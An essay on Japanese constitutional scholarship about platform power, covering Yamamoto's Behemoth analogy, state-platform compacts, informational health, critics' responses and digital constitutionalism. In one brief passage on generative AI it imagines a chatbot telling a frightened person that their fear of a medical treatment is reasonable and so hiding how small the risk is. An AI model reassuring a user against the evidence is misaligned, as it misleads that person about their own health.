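Yamamoto compares the platforms to Behemoth, the land monster of the Bible, much as Thomas Hobbes compared the state to Leviathan, the sea monster. The comparison is about who can make rules that others have to follow. In 2021, when Australia's parliament was debating a law to make platforms pay for news, Google threatened to withdraw services and Facebook temporarily stopped showing news there. Parliament then amended the bill. In Japan, officials had nearly decided to require websites to get users' consent before sending their browsing data to third parties. After business groups lobbied against the proposal, the 2022 law let companies notify users or publish the information instead.

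Lobbying is normal in a democracy, and the Japanese case may be little more than effective lobbying. The Australian case is more troubling because Facebook could remove news from a service that many citizens used to follow public affairs, including the debate on the bill.

Yamamoto also compares platforms with the medieval Catholic Church, which governed the same people as kings did but had its own law. The Church could excommunicate believers, and platforms can suspend users' accounts. Most believers could not read the Latin Bible, just as most users cannot read an algorithm. Yamamoto admits that equating the two would be far too crude, but the history provides three models for how states could deal with platforms in the future. A state can absorb them, as he thinks China is doing, or try to keep them out of political power, as the EU does. It can also negotiate with them as near-equals,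 as kings did in their concordats with the Church.

Yamamoto leans towards negotiation, though he says he may yet prefer the European model. He suggests that the government report its agreements with platforms to the Diet, Japan's parliament, as it does with foreign affairs. Elected members could then at least ask what the government had promised. According to Keio University's list of his papers, *KOARA(リポジトリ)収録論文等*, he wrote for a 2025 series whose subtitles include "How to Settle the Battle of Monsters" and "How to Tame the Monsters".

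Yamamoto doesn't want the state, his Leviathan, to simply defeat the platforms, because a platform can sometimes restrain a government. Platforms suspended Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, and Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. But this protection depends on who owns the company. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and restored Trump's account, then worked in Trump's administration in 2025. Voters cannot remove a platform's owner, and they have little protection if platforms and the government become allies.

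A company researcher at the discussion said that ordinary people don't much care whether a state or a company serves them, and feel that platforms give them more in return for their data than the state does. If so, a government that stands up to the platforms may get little credit from voters.

### Informational health and its critics

Yamamoto and Toriumi's main proposal for users is "informational health". In the lecture, Yamamoto defines it as a state in which people take in varied information in a balanced way and pay attention to whether it is genuine and safe. This gives them some immunity to disinformation and lets them pursue happiness as they see it. Toriumi explained that the idea came from looking for cases in which people resist short-term desires, such as eating less of something delicious for the sake of their health. The pair first called for a "digital diet", but dropped the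 phrase from their May 2023 proposal because it sounded like restricting information.

Toriumi had already built tools that let Twitter users check whether they were hearing mostly from one group, and whether a topic was widely popular or promoted by a few people. The tools stopped working after Twitter became X and began charging researchers for data. Toriumi estimated that restarting them would cost about ten million yen a year. This is a small example of Behemoth's power, because the platform controlled the data that users needed to examine their information diets.

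Yamamoto would divide the work among several groups. Schools could teach people how disinformation works, much as Japan has taught children about nutrition. News organisations could stop writing misleading headlines and cooperate more with fact-checkers. He thinks the law should at least require platforms to disclose what they do for users' informational health, so that they could compete on it. Outside auditors or joint regulation by government and industry might handle the rest. His model is Odysseus, who knew he could not resist the Sirens and had himself tied to the mast. The comparison fits limits that users set for themselves better than limits that others impose on them.

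An information-law scholar at the discussion found the food analogy attractive but doubted that it applied to politics. Scientists can agree to some extent on a balanced diet, but it is unclear who could decide what a balanced set of political opinions is. This is a serious objection to any official standard, but a much weaker one to Toriumi's tools, which show users how concentrated their sources are and let them decide what to do about it.

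Japan also has concrete reasons to worry about state influence. Shishido chaired the communications ministry's panel on the soundness of online information, with Yamamoto as deputy, and the same ministry licenses broadcasters. In the Tokyo discussion, Shishido described Japan's rules on data for AI as unstable, a weak brake that officials could still press hard. A vague legal duty to promote "healthy" information would have the same defect, because officials might leave it unused for years and then apply it to speech they disliked.

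Shishido and Toriumi disagreed about how much had gone wrong. Shishido said social media were supposed to strengthen connections between people but had turned into something else. Toriumi objected that they still do this very well. People with an unusual hobby may have no fellow enthusiasts nearby but can find many across Japan, which protects them from isolation. Toriumi blamed wider social change for the decline of neighbourhood ties. Shishido agreed that social media did much good and asked how to keep that good while removing the harm. A rule that broke up every like-minded group would not achieve this, because communities of hobbyists and of conspiracy theorists may have the same structure.

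Japan's Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025, takes a narrower approach. Large platforms designated by the communications ministry must give people a clear way to request the removal of posts that violate their rights, employ specialists to examine the requests, and generally reply within seven days, though the platforms still decide whether to remove a post. They must also publish their criteria for removing posts and suspending accounts, notify users whose posts they remove, and report each year on how they applied the rules.

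The Act does not regulate how platforms rank posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, and platforms that reach at least 45 million people in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Users in Japan have that choice only if the platform decides to offer it.

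## How scholars responded and how Yamamoto revised the argument, 2023 to 2026

Japan's parliament has let platforms decide how to rank posts, and scholars who cite Yamamoto's 2023 book have asked whether the constitution requires the state to do more. Reviews of the book are hard to find. The clearest responses are two articles on platform regulation, one sympathetic and one critical. Their references show that the book covers free speech and platform power, the subjects of Yamamoto's 2024 lecture.

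### A balanced default feed

The sympathetic article is *A Sketch of State Intervention in the Information Space* (2026) by Kento Yamamoto, who has also written on digital constitutionalism. It cites "The Sunset of the Marketplace of Ideas", an essay in the book. In the book, Tatsuhiko Yamamoto argues that the constitution gives the state a duty to help bring about fair and free competition among ideas. Kento Yamamoto thinks anyone who favours state intervention would naturally begin by rethinking the marketplace theory, and offers an argument for rethinking it.

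The marketplace theory justifies free speech by its results, such as finding the truth or keeping democracy working, whereas some people value free speech for itself, because speaking one's mind is part of being an autonomous person. If free speech is a means to an end, keeping the government out makes sense only where doing so serves that end. It may have served that end when professional publishers addressed readers who had time to check what they read. Kento Yamamoto therefore treats non-intervention as a rule that suits some media and not others. A government could misuse this reasoning whenever it disliked the results of a debate, so Kento Yamamoto includes the state's trustworthiness among the things to consider.

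The article then draws on broadcasting law as a model. Nobuyoshi Ashibe, a leading postwar constitutional scholar, argued that commercial stations competing for ratings would all drift towards the same popular programmes, so the law could require a balance. Yasuo Hasebe, another constitutional scholar, objected that stations don't know exactly what viewers like and will naturally vary their programmes to spread the risk. Kento Yamamoto replies that platforms know their users' tastes far better, so offering variety may be the riskier choice for them. Two neighbours' feeds may look different, but each can be monotonous for its reader. Toriumi's point about music services suggests this isn't true of every platform.

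Japan's Broadcasting Act requires the main broadcasters to balance culture, education, news and entertainment, and to publish how much time they give each. Kento Yamamoto suggests a similar balance for a platform's default feed, with users free to switch to one designed to hold their attention. Companies could write and publish their own standards, and an outside body could check them. The baseball fan might then see the story about the school closing without asking for it.

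Somebody would have to define the categories, and Kento Yamamoto warns that a government could use them to bury views it disliked. The case for regulating broadcasters has also long been weakened by the lack of scientific proof of how much influence they have. The case for regulating social media has the same weakness, as the mixed results of the experiments on feeds show.

### The objection to a compact with platforms

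The critical article is *The Constitutional Basis for Requiring Platforms to Control the Information They Carry* (2025) by Atsushi Umino, a professor at Keio's Faculty of Environment and Information Studies. Umino accepts that platforms need some control but objects to how Yamamoto's book would achieve it. Yamamoto proposes that the state and the platforms make "compacts" and cooperate strategically to protect basic rights, an arrangement he calls "constitutional feudalism". Platforms would stay independent enough to restrain the state, while cooperating enough for the state to restrain them.

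Umino has three objections. First, platforms are private companies with their own freedom of expression and property rights, however large they become. Second, nobody has said how large a company must be before it counts as something like a state. Third, it is unclear why the state should make a compact when it could pass a law, or how a compact would settle a conflict if the company invoked its own rights.

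The objection about size is the weakest, since the EU's Digital Services Act already draws a line by number of users. Any such line is somewhat arbitrary, but so are many legal thresholds. The objection about compacts is much stronger. The Diet debates bills in public and courts can review the laws it passes, whereas a compact comes out of bargaining. Yamamoto suggests that the government report its agreements to the Diet, which would allow some scrutiny, but perhaps only after the bargain was made. His best reply is probably the contact-tracing app, because a Japanese law could not easily have made Google and Apple redesign their software during a pandemic. That supports using compacts alongside laws, but not in place of them.

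A compact could also bring the state and the platforms too close together. *What Is Digital Authoritarianism?* (2026), part of a series on digital constitutionalism in Akashi Shoten's online magazine Web Akashi, favours a definition by the researchers Tony Roberts and Marjoke Oosterom that covers companies as well as governments. Either can use digital technology to repress people and so help someone keep or gain political power. Some companies do so under pressure and others willingly. One of the article's examples is NSO Group, an Israeli company that has sold its phone spyware, Pegasus, to more than 40 states. A compact could make it harder for a platform to refuse if a government wanted such help.

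### Constitutional law or ordinary legislation?

The dispute over compacts is part of a wider debate about digital constitutionalism. Kento Yamamoto (2023), in *The EU's AI Bill and Digital Constitutionalism*, traces the idea to two legal scholars who saw that whoever writes software can exercise power through it. In 1999 Brian Fitzgerald, in Australia, proposed controlling that power through ordinary laws on copyright, contracts, competition and privacy. A year later Paul Schiff Berman, in the United States, wanted courts to apply constitutional norms to private conduct as well.

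Nicolas Suzor, apparently the first to use the term "digital constitutionalism", took a middle position in 2010 by using constitutional values such as the rule of law to judge platforms' terms of service. In 2018 he assessed 14 major platforms this way. Kento Yamamoto follows the legal scholar Edoardo Celeste in separating the aim of digital constitutionalism from the means of achieving it. Someone can therefore support digital constitutionalism without wanting the constitution to bind companies directly.

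In the 2026 article, Kento Yamamoto lists five possible means. Courts could apply the constitution directly, or the country could amend it. Parliament could turn constitutional values into statutes. Critics could judge companies' own rules against those values, and citizens could draft bills of rights for the internet.

Web Akashi's *ELSI and Digital Constitutionalism* (2026) adds the study of a technology's ethical, legal and social effects while scientists are still developing it. This practice dates from 1988, when James Watson, head of the Human Genome Project, said 3% of its research budget should go to such studies. The article suggests the law might one day require them for some projects. It also describes a voluntary effort, Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", which trains a model to judge its own answers against a written list of principles. The 2023 list drew partly on the Universal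 Declaration of Human Rights. A company can rewrite such a document whenever it likes, so despite the name it does not limit the company as a constitution limits a government.

Other scholars doubt that the new term "digital constitutionalism" is needed. According to Umino, Sogabe has noted that constitutional law already has theories about how rights affect relations between private parties. Komamura complained that the discussion no longer took into account that platforms are profit-making businesses. Kento Yamamoto concedes much of this, acknowledging that constitutional scholars already worried about powerful private bodies and looked to statutes to control them, and that digital constitutionalism may turn out to be only a convenient name for a group of studies.

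Yamamoto answered a similar complaint about novelty in his March 2026 dedication to Komamura's retirement volume, though he didn't mention the 2023 book. The dedication discusses a 2025 survey in the journal *Public Law Research* that referred to a "Keio school" of scholars who study rapid technological change. Yamamoto imagines Komamura frowning at the label, as a joke about people who chase anything new. He replies that work on AI and brain technology leads back to basic questions of modern constitutionalism, such as what an individual is and what power is.

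Most of these scholars expect much of the practical response to AI to come through legislation. They disagree about whether the constitution requires that legislation and, if so, under which clause. Critics can call parliament's inaction a constitutional failure only if the constitution obliges it to act.

The choice of clause affects what the law would do. Sogabe relies on the people's right to know, which scholars usually derive from the free-speech clause of Article 21. In 2017 the Supreme Court said broadcasting should give substance to this right, and Sogabe infers that the state must act when people get too little of the information democracy needs. Umino replies that the clause protects people's freedom to speak, not the circulation of what they say. Officials would also have to decide which information serves the right to know.

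Umino turns to another clause of Article 21, which protects the secrecy of communications. In 2021 the Supreme Court said that people communicate trusting that this secrecy is protected, and that their trust deserves protection. Umino infers that the state must maintain an environment where people can communicate safely, and that platforms must try to remove posts that threaten network security or seriously harm other people's rights. Several leading scholars apply the clause only to confidential messages. Umino answers that its wording has no such limit, and that it is hard to say which posts are public when users can forward almost anything.

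It is awkward that Umino, after criticising Yamamoto for losing sight of the private status of platforms, applies a constitutional clause to them directly, though only to their handling of other people's messages. Umino's theory would also not help the baseball fan, whose feed contains no harmful posts. Sogabe's theory might, because it concerns what people fail to receive. This brings it closer to Yamamoto's main worry, even though Sogabe is sceptical about digital constitutionalism.

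### Yokota's earlier doubts

Yokota's 2019 review of *AI and the Constitution* predates the 2023 book, but the study group Yokota consulted raised objections that apply to both. Some members asked whether a machine might be better at decisions with fixed legal conditions than an official, who might have favourites. Yokota replied that officials sometimes have to consider circumstances that nobody has turned into data. Yokota also pointed out that explaining a system to the official who uses it doesn't help an applicant if the official can't explain it to them.

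Yokota also saw a reason the group's doubt that the book's ideals fit Japan could grow. People support protections for minorities and criminal suspects partly because they can imagine needing them themselves. If software divides people into groups that rarely meet, they may find this harder to imagine, and constitutional principles will seem further from real life. So if Yamamoto is right about these segments, it may become harder to persuade people that the problem matters.

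### Generative AI and the Constitution for Technology

The subtitles of Yamamoto's papers for the 2025 series *Monsterizing Platform Power and Law* suggest that he still hoped states and platforms would reach an accommodation. His 2026 talk for the Science Council of Japan, *Constitutional Law, "Faith", and Science*, is more about what happens to people's thinking. By then he co-directed Keio's X Dignity Center, which he and three colleagues founded in 2025 to study dignity in the age of AI.

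Yamamoto argues in his abstract that both science and democracy depend on rational communication and critical scrutiny, and that the attention economy undermines them. Modern constitutions tried to keep divisions of faith out of public life, partly by separating religion from the state. He thinks recommendation algorithms are bringing these divisions back, in what he calls algorithmic "religious wars".

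Generative AI adds two problems, the first of which is the "ultimate filter bubble". A recommendation system selects from posts that other people wrote, so its user may still come across a stranger's opinion, whereas a chatbot writes its answer for one person. For example, a chatbot might assure someone who is afraid of a medical treatment that the fear is reasonable, and that person might never learn how small the risk is. But a chatbot can also explain the evidence patiently to someone who would never have looked for it, so its effect depends largely on how the company trains it.

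The other problem is "cognitive offloading", or handing over one's thinking to a machine. People have always relied on doctors, newspapers and friends to do some of their thinking, and Yamamoto had accepted "hybrid" decisions if people chose which part to hand over. Cognitive offloading could make that condition harder to meet, because choosing what to hand over also takes thought, and people may get worse at it if they ask the machine to help them choose.

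To control the companies, Yamamoto proposes a "Constitution for Technology" that would allow democratic monitoring and regulation of their "pastoral power". The philosopher Michel Foucault used this phrase for power that works like a shepherd's, by knowing and guiding each member of the flock for its own good. The phrase suits a personalised service better than the image of Behemoth does, because a platform usually gets people to do what it wants by being helpful. It also continues Yamamoto's comparison with the medieval Church.

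The abstract is too short to show whether this constitution would be an amendment, a statute or a set of principles that companies agree to follow. These would differ greatly in force. Umino's question about compacts applies here too. If a statute would be enough, calling it a constitution adds little, unless the name means that later parliaments could not easily weaken it.

### Autonomous Individual 2.0

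Yamamoto also wants the law to adopt a new picture of the person, "Autonomous Individual 2.0", which accepts that people are vulnerable. He links this picture to informational health. Parts of the idea predate 2026. A section of the 2024 lecture is headed "Reason Has Limits", and his image of Odysseus at the mast also describes someone who plans for his own weakness.

In the new picture, Yamamoto concedes the objection that the autonomous individual was always an idealisation, but keeps autonomy as an aim for the law. Kudo had taken a similar position in *AI and the Constitution*, calling the strong individual a fiction that institutions should sustain. But under Kudo's approach the law would keep treating people as strong while helping them to be so, whereas under Yamamoto's it would openly start from the premise that they are weak.

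A court that assumes a strong individual may accept a tap on "agree" as consent, while a court that assumes a vulnerable one could ask whether the app gave the user a fair chance to refuse. Japanese consumer law already does something similar by giving people eight days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller. Kento Yamamoto's balanced default feed would also fit this approach, since it would protect people who never change their settings and leave everyone else free to change theirs.

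Protecting people who don't want protection is harder to justify. A government that sees its citizens as vulnerable has a ready excuse for shielding them from speech it considers misleading. The fiction of the strong individual, however unrealistic, makes that excuse harder to use. Kudo's chapter discusses a possible safeguard, letting people choose the system that steers them. A reader could then leave a "healthy" feed as easily as an addictive one. But Kudo acknowledges that it is unclear who would guarantee this choice, or what people could do if denied it.

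The new picture does less to answer the doubt about Japan. Even if everyone is vulnerable, that does not mean the law should help them govern themselves. A ministry could accept everything Yamamoto says about human weakness and conclude that it should manage people's information for them. He still needs the argument from Article 13, that people must be allowed to design their own lives, to resist that conclusion.
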